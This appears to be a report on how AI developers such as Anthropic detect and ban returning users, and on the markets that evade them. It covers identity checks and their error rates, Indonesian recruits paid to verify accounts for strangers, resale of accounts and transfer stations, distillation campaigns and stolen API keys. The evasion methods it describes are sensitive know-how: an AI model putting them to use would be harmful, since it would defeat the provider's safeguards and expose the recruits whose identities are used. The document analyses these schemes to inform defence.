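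A developer can also test a suspected link between two accounts by experiment. In another of Khilar's trials, the server delayed the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds. If the same program was using both accounts, a delay on one made its next request on the other arrive late. Because the delays were random, the server could calculate exactly how likely such a pattern was to arise by chance. None of the 50 groups of simulated human users triggered a false alarm at the 1% level. The delays slowed answers by 76 milliseconds on average, which few people would notice.

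### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic has built what it calls behavioural fingerprinting systems, and tools that detect coordinated activity across many accounts. It has not published how they work. According to its page *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from these tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then examine the user's activity, identify who is responsible if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved. In July 2026, Chang reported that the company had stepped up its detection of people reaching Claude from China through indirect channels.

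The company also shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. These are details, such as a network address, that might help them recognise the same operation. In some of the distillation cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) also describes cases publicly so that other developers can recognise the patterns. Sharing helps against users who move from one developer to another, but it can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly connects an office network with fraud, others may suspect everyone who works there.

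Anthropic reports its best results against distillation. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its safety system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of innocent cases. Khilar says the bans often came within two hours of an account joining a campaign.

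This is impressive, but it doesn't measure how well Anthropic recognises returning users. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before an answer, which is especially valuable as training data. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes both limits on moving that reasoning between accounts and a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. A banned user who only wants help with programming might not trigger either.

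Some defences don't require the developer to recognise anyone. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes one that relies on the randomness in a model's answers. Normally, if 50 accounts ask similar questions, they get 50 independent answers, which together make good training data. Under the proposal, each account's answers are still indistinguishable from normal ones, but they are statistically related to the answers other accounts get, so the extra accounts add less information. No honest customer can lose an account by mistake under this method, but it would not stop a fraudster, who needs only one good answer.

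### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if its targets are rare. As an invented example, suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 50,000 belong to banned users who have returned. Its detector catches 90% of those 50,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts.

| | Returning users | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |
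| Flagged | 45,000 | 99,500 | 144,500 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 9,850,500 | 9,855,500 |

The detector flags 144,500 accounts, but only 45,000, or 31%, belong to banned users who have returned. If the developer banned every flagged account, it would remove more than two honest customers for each evader.

The detector in this example is also much better than the one for Wikipedia. An AUC doesn't translate directly into a false-alarm rate, but we can estimate one by assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. On that assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 that wrongly flagged 1% of honest users would catch only about 20% of returning ones. To catch 90%, it would have to flag about 42% of honest users, or over 4 million people.

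A lower false-positive rate makes a detector's flags much more reliable. At a rate of 0.1%, the detector in the table would wrongly flag 9,950 accounts, and 82% of its flags would be right. This assumes the rate is per account. If a detector instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of requests, and its errors were independent, an honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

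The developer can also search where returning users are more common, by starting from accounts it has already banned. Suppose 2,000 accounts have strong links to banned ones, and 400 of them belong to returning users. The same detector would flag 360 of those 400 and only 16 of the others, so 96% of its flags would be right. In practice it would do worse, because the other 1,600 belong to the colleagues and relatives who look most like evaders. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, only 53% of its flags would be right.

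### Further proof and appeals

Because so many flags can be wrong, it makes sense for a developer to ask for more evidence before banning anyone. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify their identity during "routine platform integrity checks". An honest customer can show a document and take a selfie in a few minutes, but a mistaken ban can make them lose their work.

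Suppose the service in the invented example asks all 144,500 flagged users for further proof. If 95% of the honest users pass and 80% of the returning users fail, the service bans 4,975 honest users and 36,000 returning ones. About 88% of its bans are now correct, up from 31%, but it lets through 9,000 returning users whom the detector had flagged. The second check helps this much only because it uses different evidence. Looking up the same shared card again would add no new information.

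Even so, nearly 5,000 honest people would lose their accounts and could regain them only by appealing. Appeals are particularly important for this kind of ban because the developer often has no record of the innocent explanation, such as a business trip or a family's shared card.

Anthropic overturned about 10.6% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3%. The increase could mean the company was banning more people by mistake, or had got better at correcting its mistakes. Neither percentage shows how often Anthropic's bans were mistaken overall, because most banned users never appealed and reviewers can also be wrong.

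Some users complain that they get little chance to explain themselves. IT之家's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), a sensational article on a Chinese technology news site, includes several such complaints. One person reported losing a new account after 15 minutes, before sending any messages. If that is accurate, Anthropic must have relied on evidence such as sign-up details or network location, since there was no conduct to judge. Another, a Max subscriber, said Anthropic rejected their appeal with only a general reference to its usage policy, then told them the decision was final.

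Anthropic has a reason to be vague, because a detailed explanation would tell real evaders how it had recognised them. But an honest customer who doesn't know what looked suspicious can't tell whether to send a boarding pass or a letter from their employer.

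## What does an identity check prove?

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government document and a selfie. Neither ChatGPT nor Google's Gemini required this at the time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude*. An identity check links an account to a named person more firmly than a network address or a payment card does, but it is much harder to establish that the same person uses the account afterward.

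### How Anthropic's check works

Anthropic hired Persona, a US identity-verification company, to run the checks. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. The document must be a physical original, so screenshots, photocopies and digital licences don't count. People who fail can try again several times before they have to contact Anthropic.

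Besides its routine integrity checks, Anthropic may ask for verification when someone uses "certain capabilities" or for other safety and compliance reasons. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that a spokesperson described the triggers more narrowly in April, saying the check applied to a small number of accounts with signs of fraud or abuse. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that in June another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said the check was for users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal instead of losing the account outright. This explanation is more ordinary than the theory that Anthropic was preparing to admit only US citizens.

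A comparison of the old and new privacy policies by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows what the "Verification Data" section that took effect on 8 July covers:

- an image of the document and the details on it, such as the ID number and date of birth
- a photo or video of the user
- facial geometry templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face that software can compare
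- the result of the check

Anthropic had by then been collecting documents for nearly three months under a policy with no such category.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the July changes apply only to its Free, Pro and Max plans, not to the Team and Enterprise plans or the API. However, Anthropic has since extended its verification checks to businesses. Someone verifying an organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number, as well as their own photo ID.

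Anthropic has also changed other parts of its help page since Anthropic introduced the check.

| | Original version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have to verify | Individuals | Individuals and organisations |
| Device for the selfie | Phone or webcam | Phone |
| Who may use the data | Persona | "Fraud prevention partners" |
| Deletion | Persona must delete the data within limits set by Anthropic | Not mentioned |
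| Examples of reasons for a ban after verification | Repeated policy violations, an unsupported location, breach of the terms, being under 18 | Repeated violations of the Usage Policy or terms |

Location still matters under Anthropic's terms, which still include the regional policy. But the shorter list of reasons makes it harder for a user who has just lost an account to work out why.

### How OpenAI's check differs

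OpenAI started verifying organisations that use its API a year earlier, in April 2025. Verification gave them access to more advanced models, and one person's ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

OpenAI's current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, are broader. OpenAI may require identity verification, business verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features or models. It may check a business against official registration or tax records. The 90-day period no longer appears, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may block access for anyone who tries to verify more.

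Under that limit, an operator evading bans with 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 people to verify them all. Anthropic's help page has no equivalent rule.

Failing the check usually has milder consequences at OpenAI, where customers who fail keep the access they already had. But the process can be inflexible. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that verification had locked because of a language mismatch in the software that reads documents. Support staff replied that the system did not allow retries and they could not reset it. OpenAI's current page leaves open the possibility of retries or appeals in some cases, but staff still cannot override a result.

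### The document, the face and the user

A single identity check tests whether the document is genuine and whether the face matches it. It does not test whether the verified person is the one who uses the account afterwards, which the developer may also want to know. The table shows which part of the check could catch different kinds of deception.

| What happens | Document check | Face check | Later use of the account |
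|---|---|---|---|
| Someone presents a forged document with their own photo | Could catch it | Finds a match | By the person who took the selfie |
| Someone presents another person's genuine document | Finds nothing wrong | Could catch it | By the impostor |
| Someone verifies honestly, then hands over the account | Finds nothing wrong | Finds a match | By a stranger |

The Indonesians who opened accounts for customers in China are an example of the case in the last row, so better document scanners and face-matching software would not have stopped them.

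A banned user may also pass a check with their own passport, because the developer can recognise them only if it has a record of who held the banned account. If Anthropic has verified only a small share of its users, as its spokespeople suggest, it probably has no identity document for most of the people it has banned.

### How well the software works

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial systems for each part of the process, in a programme called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. It does not name the vendors, so the results don't show how well Persona performs.

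Document checks did worst. The testers used identity documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes from a government laboratory. Of seven systems, five accepted too many fakes and four refused too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, which is harder than checking documents from two American states.

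Matching a selfie to the photo on a document worked better. Ten of 16 systems met all the minimum standards, and five met a stricter set of goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. For the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common between demographically similar people as between random pairs, Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports. A system that rarely mistakes one stranger for another may therefore do less well against someone who has borrowed a look-alike's passport.

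Matching alone can't distinguish a person from a photograph of that person, so a liveness check looks for signs that a real face is in front of the camera. In an active check, the user has to do something, such as blink or turn their head. A passive check examines an ordinary photo or video for signs of a printed picture, a mask or another fake.

Testers grade liveness checks on two error rates:

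impostors accepted = fake presentations accepted ÷ all fake presentations

genuine users rejected = genuine presentations rejected ÷ all genuine presentations

The software typically gives each image a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be to pass. A stricter cut-off stops more impostors but rejects more genuine users, so the share of impostors accepted means little without the share of genuine users rejected, and vice versa.

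The US standards institute NIST dealt with this in 2023 by holding one error rate at 1% and measuring the other. Ngan, Grother and Hom's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* reports the results for passive checks. NIST tested 82 algorithms against nine types of attack and found that combining several algorithms could improve accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*.

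The Homeland Security programme has more recent figures. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers its tests of six active and 12 passive systems. Eight of the passive systems met at least the minimum standard for letting genuine users through, but only one met the standard for stopping impostors. Three of the active systems met that standard. These are some of the better results:

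| System | Type | Impostors accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| An unnamed vendor | Active | 0% | About 6% |

These rates don't measure the share of verified accounts that are fraudulent, because that share also depends on how many impostors apply and how often they try. The test used fakes presented to a camera, so it doesn't show how well the systems detect fabricated video that bypasses the camera.

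Ordinary conditions can make these systems reject considerably more genuine users. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh et al., 2026) tested nine passive systems on 634 volunteers with three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers considered anything under 3% acceptable. In office lighting with a staff member to help, seven systems stayed below 3% on every phone. Only four did when volunteers took their own selfies through an automatic app, and only one did in dim light.

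From these results, Howard and colleagues estimated that a typical system rejecting 1.4% of genuine users in good conditions would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Anthropic sensibly advises people who fail to retake the photo in better lighting.

An honest user has to get through every part of the check, so the errors accumulate. Suppose the document check wrongly refuses 5% of honest users, the face match 1% and the liveness check 2.8%. If the errors are independent, the share who pass at the first attempt is

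0.95 × 0.99 × 0.972 ≈ 91%

Retries would raise that figure, but some people have a worn document or a poor camera and will keep failing for the same reason.

### What repeated checks add

If a developer asks for another selfie a month after the first, the account's buyer has to find the original owner or fool the software. The seller then has to stay available after the sale, which makes the account more expensive to maintain and less reliable for the buyer. Unannounced checks with short deadlines would be harder for buyers and sellers to prepare for, but honest customers who were travelling or ill would also miss them.

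Repeated checks still don't show who uses the account between checks. The owner can take a selfie whenever the developer asks, while a reseller's server sends strangers' requests through the account. API requests normally come from a customer's software, so there may be no person present to compare with the passport photo.

The cost to honest users grows with every check. At a 2.8% rejection rate, and assuming independent errors, the chance that an honest customer fails at least one of 12 monthly liveness checks is

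1 − 0.972¹² ≈ 29%

Allowing one retry each time would cut this to about 0.9% if errors were independent. In practice they would not be, so some customers would fail repeatedly and many would never fail. Retries also help impostors. A fake with a 3.3% chance of passing each time has about a 6.5% chance of passing at least one of two independent attempts.

A developer can instead secure each login. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required passkeys for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security researchers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey is a cryptographic credential stored on a physical device, and members must log in with it after passing the identity check. This makes a verified account much harder to steal, because a password alone is no longer enough. It does less to stop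 a willing seller, who can hand over the device with the account.

A developer therefore has to look for evidence of a handover in how the account is used, such as a sudden change of country, language and working hours just after verification.

### Why a valid document can lead to a ban

Passing an identity check does not entitle anyone to an account. A genuine document may show that its owner is under 18 or lives somewhere Anthropic doesn't serve. A developer could also find that the name belongs to someone it has already banned.

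When a ban follows an identity check, something other than the document may have caused it. Anthropic says it asks for verification partly because an account already looks suspicious, and a passport doesn't remove suspicion raised by a shared payment card or a pattern of prohibited requests. The user, who sees only that the ban came after the upload, may reasonably conclude that the document caused it.

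Most passports show the holder's citizenship but not their current address, so a driving licence or residence permit may be better evidence of where someone lives. Anthropic's regional policy has no rule against particular nationalities. Yet in Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), some users say they lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports. Anthropic has not commented. If it treats a passport as proof of residence, it is excluding emigrants whom its own rules allow.

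OpenAI avoids some of this ambiguity by requiring an ID from a supported country and accepting residence permits. A Russian citizen living in Spain could presumably verify with a Spanish permit, but someone on a long-term visa with no local photo ID might not have an acceptable document.

### The privacy dispute

People can change a leaked password but not their face. Anthropic says it collects only the minimum it needs and does not train its models on identity data. It also treats biometric verification as a choice, and its privacy policy lists consent as one legal basis for using the data. But a flagged user has little choice if refusing means losing the account.

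It is also unclear how long the data will be kept. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* pointed out that the original help page gave no specific retention period, and neither does the later version. The retention period also matters legally. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* mentions the Illinois biometric privacy law, which requires companies to publish a schedule for destroying facial data.

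Anthropic handles age checks differently. *Age assurance on Claude* says that Anthropic's age-check provider, Yoti, deletes selfies and documents as soon as it has checked the user's age. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. This protects privacy better, but it would be less useful against ban evasion, because a developer that keeps no record of whom it has verified can't limit each person to one account or review a disputed identity check.

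Some users object to Persona in particular. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the surveillance-technology company Palantir, has backed Persona through his firm Founders Fund, which has also invested in Anthropic. When the messaging platform Discord tested Persona's age checks in February 2026, Discord users pointed out the link to Thiel. Security researchers then found some of Persona's code exposed on servers authorised for US government use. Discord apologised for not explaining the test and dropped its plans to use Persona.

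Persona fixed the exposure, dismissed the Discord users' concerns as "conspiracies", and said it did not work with federal agencies, including Homeland Security and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. An investment doesn't give Thiel access to anyone's passport, and the exposed material was website code, not identity documents. The incident is still a fair reason to ask how carefully Persona protects its systems. Anthropic says that it sets the rules for the data, that Persona encrypts it, and that the contract limits what Persona may do with it. Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems, but its staff can view them through Persona's platform.

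Although Persona stores the images, governments could demand them from either Persona or Anthropic. A government that also demanded the account's conversations could link a named person to what they had asked Claude.

The July privacy policy changed the rules on such disclosures. The old policy said Anthropic might give regulators personal data in response to their requests or to assist investigations. The new one refers to an "enforceable governmental request", which sounds stricter, but it also names law enforcement and lets Anthropic share data without such a request if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, address fraud or enforce its terms. The old policy already allowed some disclosures of this kind.

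Anthropic says on its help page that it will not share identity data beyond its fraud prevention partners except in response to valid legal process. The disclosure rules in its privacy policy set no such limit for Verification Data. Anthropic could remove doubt about whether the limit applies by adding it to the policy.

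## Where do replacement accounts come from, and what do they cost?

Some people who lose an account open another. An employee of the Russian company A-Ya Expert lost access to Claude during the bans of October 2026. The company's founder, Roman Dushkin, said the employee registered again and kept working, according to Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026).

A new account of this kind survives only if Anthropic doesn't connect it with the old one and finds no new reason to ban it. The second condition may be harder for a programmer who is still in Moscow, since whatever exposed the first account can expose the next. Dushkin spoke soon after the bans, and the employee's new account may not have lasted.

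Identity checks make it much harder to keep registering, because anyone can create another email address but most people have only one or two identity documents, all showing the same face. Someone whose passport is already attached to a banned account may need another person's identity to pass the next check. However, Kommersant also found posts by users in unsupported countries who had passed a check and kept their accounts.

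### Misuse actors who came back

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have caught people who returned after a ban for misuse. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian propaganda operation called "Stop News". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the operation returned to ChatGPT and wrote for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets as before. OpenAI banned its accounts again.

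By then the operation was generating far fewer images and more scripts for short videos, and it made the videos with other companies' AI tools. It never drew a large audience. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, although one of its TikTok videos reached 63,300 views.

OpenAI says that scam centres, too, very often try to start again after a disruption, with slightly different behaviour. After WhatsApp shut down the "investment groups" of one centre, probably in Cambodia, the scammers wrote messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them.

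Other actors reappear on another developer's models. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI linked to an actor it had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI later warned Anthropic about repeat offenders on ChatGPT, and Anthropic then found an operation using Claude to write Kenyan political tweets, in batches of 50, that were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such actors may use different models at different stages of their work. A ban by one developer may therefore remove only one of the several tools they use.

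Anthropic also describes a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news, including at least 300 invented stories. The person rotated accounts partly to get around usage limits, so the additional accounts were not necessarily replacements for banned ones. Anthropic expects the people behind the operation to open new accounts and has built detection based on how they work.

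Nobody can calculate a return rate from these cases, because the companies chose which ones to publish and, like Wikipedia, knew only about the people they had caught. "Stop News" was probably easier to recognise than most because it went back to the same fake outlets.

### Paid recruits in Indonesia

People who can't pass an identity check can pay someone else to pass it for them. For an investigation published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Cheng interviewed Indonesians who opened accounts, brokers who arranged the work, and customers.

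In early November 2026, "Victoria", a 24-year-old who asked Cheng not to use her real name, answered an offer on X. The brokers gave her an email address and a payment card, which she used to open a Claude account and buy a subscription. She earned 16,000 rupiah, a little under a dollar, which she estimated was 3% of her monthly income, implying an income of about $30 a month. She never learned who would use the account.

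Azwa, a university student, did one job herself and then began recruiting. Each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah (just under $3). The recruit got 30,000 and Azwa kept 20,000, enough for a meal. She thinks she invited about 20 people. If all of them had finished a job, she would have made about $22, but some payment cards didn't work, and a failed face check ended the job. Bagong Suyanto, a sociologist at Airlangga University, told Cheng that Indonesians who do informal work often don't ask who is paying, especially when the amount is small.

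Customers like Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image generator with four employees, sustain this market. He needs the usage allowance of six or seven accounts on Max, Claude's more expensive individual plan, and estimates that he has lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. He opened some of them himself and bought others.

Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, lost two accounts and then paid a reseller 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Claude Max account. When he tried to sign in, someone had already changed the password, and he never got in. The seller offered a refund after Shen complained publicly, but Shen was still waiting for it when Cheng's article went to press.

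A recruiter claimed in a video to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle to collect accounts from villagers, but Cheng could confirm only part of the story. One shot matched a river bend in East Java, and a photo posted by one of the recruiter's companions matched a restaurant on Sumatra. These locations fit the journey but don't show that any villager completed an identity check. HK01's *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業* (2026), an article from a Hong Kong news site, reports that the Indonesian outlets Tirto and Siberaman also concluded that the photos in circulation don't prove any completed deals. The evidence for the online piecework is better, since Cheng spoke to two people who had done it separately, though the pay figures are self-reported.

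On 8 November, Siberaman counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks. A price-tracking site showed 17 of the offers as in stock. One seller offered a choice of identities from Bangladesh, the Philippines, Kenya or Indonesia, and warned that the account might be banned immediately after the check, with no refund. Siberaman could not confirm that anyone had completed a purchase, so the count measures advertised offers, not completed sales. Several of the sellers may also depend on the same brokers.

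The table compares what recruits say they earned with what sellers asked and what Shen paid.

| What the money is for | Amount | In dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria's pay for one account | 16,000 rupiah | 0.87 | Cheng |
| Pay for one of Azwa's recruits | 30,000 rupiah | 1.63 | Cheng |
| Cheapest listed help with an identity check | 65 yuan | 10 | Cheng |
| One shop's fee for an identity check | | 20 | Cheng |
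| Ready-made account on the Pro plan | 350 yuan | 53 | HK01 |
| Max account that Shen bought | 1,250 yuan | 190 | Cheng |
| Most expensive ready-made account | 2,400 yuan | 365 | HK01 |

If the shop that charged $20 paid its recruits what Azwa's recruits earned, about 8% of the fee would go to the person whose face it used. The rest would cover brokers, failed attempts and profit.

Sellers have also considered using fake documents instead of recruiting real people. Users of Chinese forums discuss services that generate such documents with AI, according to SecurityLab's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site. But these users complain about the quality and warn that the services may be harvesting customers' photographs.

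Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, analysed more than 27 million selfies from across all its clients that it had rejected for signs of fraud in the first half of 2026. Of these attempts, 76.5% did not involve AI-generated images. The figures exclude anyone who passed, so they don't show how often a real person takes the selfie and then gives the account to someone else. In September Persona introduced a tool for re-examining suspicious completed checks, which might catch some of these people. SecurityLab notes that nobody outside the two companies knows whether Anthropic uses it.

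### An older trade in crypto accounts

The trade in verified accounts predates Claude. Cryptocurrency exchanges also check their customers' identities and exclude some countries, and people have been selling verified exchange accounts since at least 2019. That year, reporters from a Chinese outlet watched an investor in Beijing pay 600 yuan (about $90) for someone else's identity documents, which the investor used to qualify for a sale of new digital tokens on the exchange Binance.

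In 2021 a researcher at the security firm ZeroFox described a group that paid freelancers $5 to $10 for each account they opened, verified and handed over. By 2024, recruiters in Indonesian Facebook groups were offering 25,000 to 30,000 rupiah for a verified account on the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

Cheng calculates that the higher Indonesian offer, $1.88, was about 98% below the $90 the Beijing investor had paid. That doesn't mean the price of a borrowed identity fell by 98%, because the $1.88 is what a worker received, and some of the gap is the middlemen's share, as it is with Claude.

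Some of the people who supply Claude accounts had already done similar work for other platforms. A broker who took orders for Claude accounts was already arranging identity checks for crypto exchanges and for Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. He told Cheng that "for the most part, it was the same people overseas doing the work". A member of the motorcycle team said that the people in one village had been verifying Bybit accounts the year before. The broker charges individuals more per account than resellers who order in batches, because individuals take up more of his time.

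This history suggests that a workforce for getting past identity checks already existed when Anthropic introduced them. A developer that introduces the same checks now should expect sellers to adapt within weeks.

### What an account costs per day

Account prices can help show whether bans are rising because detection has improved or because evaders are registering more accounts in bulk. If detection improves, sellers lose more of their stock and have to charge more for what is left. Prices should stay low if evaders are opening more accounts only because it is easy.

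Researchers have measured what fake accounts cost on other platforms. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought bulk-registered Twitter accounts from 27 merchants for 1 to 20 cents each. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge published a price index in *Science* that tracks the cost of verifying fake accounts by text message on hundreds of platforms. The average was about $0.26 with an American phone number and $4.93 with a Japanese one.

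The cheapest listed help with a Claude identity check costs about $10, which is 38 times the price of the American text message and twice the price of the Japanese one. The comparison is rough because the Claude figure is a retail asking price for a different service, but it suggests that requiring an identity document and a face check makes a fake account considerably more expensive than requiring a phone number.

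Account prices also depend on demand, which rises when a developer releases a better model, and on whether the account includes a subscription. Many advertised Claude accounts include one, which legitimate users would also have to pay for. A price is hard to judge without knowing how long the account will last. HK01 found a seller who guaranteed only that the first login would work, and Cheng found no data on how long one shop's rented accounts stayed active.

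Suppose an account costs P and has the same chance q of a ban every day. Then, on average,

life of the account in days = 1 ÷ q

cost per day = P × q

If Shen's $190 account had worked and such accounts lasted 30 days on average, it would have cost about $6 a day, close to the $6.67 a day of an official $200-a-month subscription. If such accounts lasted five days on average, it would have cost $38 a day.

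The real cost is probably higher. If the account comes with a one-month subscription, an early ban loses the buyer some of those days, and accounts that last longer than the month don't make up for it. With a daily ban chance of 1 in 30, the buyer would get an average of only 19 days out of the month, at about $10 a day. The seller's warning about immediate bans suggests that the chance of a ban may also be highest at the start. If a quarter of accounts never worked, buyers would effectively pay $253 for each one that did.

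The next table uses the simple formula and a price of $190. The programmer's pay is an estimate based on Cheng's figure of 50,000 yuan a month, nearly three times the median for programmers in Shenzhen. The last row is based on the scale of the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, run by operators affiliated with Alibaba. CyberScoop reports that at its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts.

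| Buyer | Accounts in use | Cost if accounts last 30 days | Cost if they last five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer on median pay in Shenzhen | 1 | $190 a month, 7% of pay | $1,140 a month, 44% of pay |
| Small company such as Liu's | 7 | $1,330 a month | $7,980 a month |
| Laboratory running a campaign of that size | 3,500 | $22,000 a day | $133,000 a day |

Even $6 a day may be too much for a student or hobbyist. At $38 a day, most individual programmers would have to share an account or give up.

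Liu's company could probably afford the lower price easily. At the higher one, seven accounts would cost slightly more than a programmer on 50,000 yuan a month, about $7,500. Liu says some of his problems would stump even a programmer on that salary, so he might still pay. The price he will accept also depends on the alternatives. In November Google's Gemini traced a fault in his product that Claude could not find, and he has since added three Gemini accounts. He told Cheng that if he loses another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini.

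Either price would be negligible for a laboratory. At $38 a day per account, the campaign in the table would have paid about 4 cents per exchange. Nobody outside the campaign knows what it actually paid, but the cost of accounts is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company of Alibaba's size.

Resellers are more sensitive to how long accounts last. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter estimated that a fully used $200 subscription yields about $4,000 worth of tokens a month at official prices, or $133 a day. A reseller charging a tenth of the official price would take in about $13 a day, so an account bought for $190 would have to last about 14 days to pay for itself. If accounts lasted only five days, this reseller would lose money. A reseller charging the full official price would recover the $190 in two days.

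Some criminals avoid these costs by stealing access. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. The keys' owners paid for the usage, and the attacks appeared to come from their accounts. Raising the price of accounts does not stop people who steal keys, and may make stolen keys more valuable.

### What the recruits risk

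Recruits earn a dollar or two, but the risks to them can last much longer. A broker who supplies the email address, as Victoria's did, can also control the password and account recovery, so the recruit may be unable to close an account in their own name. *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), a post on the Indonesian blog Bhyllabus l'énigme, warns that anything done with the account traces back to the person who verified it. Anyone who keeps a copy of the recruit's document and selfie can also try them on other services. Some brokers also supply accounts on crypto exchanges, so the recruit's identity could next be used to open an account that receives stolen money.

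Recruits may also lose the chance to use these services themselves. OpenAI allows only one verification per person, so someone who sells theirs may be unable to get it back.

Singapore has considered a harsher penalty for people who give up their accounts to scammers. It requires the online marketplace Carousell to check certain sellers against government records, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enhanced Verification Measures by Carousell Under the E-Commerce Code* (2025). Scammers responded by taking over verified accounts, some of them bought on the black market. Possible countermeasures include blacklisting the Singpass, or national digital identity, of people who hand over their accounts, according to Mothership's *More scammers using Singpass-verified Carousell accounts, MHA may take further action* (2025). Reported scams on Carousell still fell by 36% in the second quarter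 of 2025, so verification may have helped even though scammers found a way around it.

Blacklisting might deter people who know what they are selling, but it would be much less fair to a villager who has never heard of Claude and thinks the selfie is for something else.

An account in someone else's name can harm the buyer too. OECD's *Biometric SIM Card Registration Misuse Causes Consumer Harm in Indonesia* (2026) describes sellers who activated SIM cards with their own face and data before selling them. This left customers with phone numbers registered to a stranger, which creates security and legal problems for both buyer and seller.

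In October 2026 Indonesia's communications ministry asked the police for help dealing with the sale of personal data (Hutasoit, 2026, *Data Pribadi Diperjualbelikan, Kemkomdigi Minta Bantuan Polri*). If the police investigated a crime committed through one of these Claude accounts, they would probably find the recruit first. The recruit's name is on the document, while even Azwa, who invited about 20 people, couldn't name the business she was working for.

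## How does unauthorised resale work, and what does it hide from the developer?

An account like the ones Azwa's recruits opened can be sold to a single buyer. It can also be added to the pool of accounts at a transfer station, whose customers never log in to Claude themselves and pay in yuan through a Chinese payment app.

WIRED's June 2026 article, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, reports that these transfer stations are a newer trade than the sale of whole accounts and are aimed at start-ups and other professional users who need steadier access. Occasional Claude users often buy a ready-made account and accept that it may not last, according to Chongluadao (2026), a Vietnamese anti-scam organisation that relays WIRED's reporting. Ngo Minh Hieu, an investigator at Chongluadao, told WIRED that similar markets have boomed on Telegram, where sellers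 offer ChatGPT and Gemini subscriptions alongside Claude.

### Who does what

Qian mapped the transfer-station market in May 2026. Its suppliers are merchants who register or buy accounts in bulk, firms that rent out foreign phone numbers, payment intermediaries, and people who get accounts through identity checks. Some engineers make a living by studying Claude's software to notice when Anthropic changes its detection.

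The operator of a transfer station buys from these suppliers, collects payment, and tries to replace accounts before Anthropic flags them. Secondary sellers buy access wholesale from operators and repackage it for individuals. The customers include programmers, companies that use Claude for internal work, and developers who build the resold model into their own apps. Users of these apps may not know that a reseller can read everything they type.

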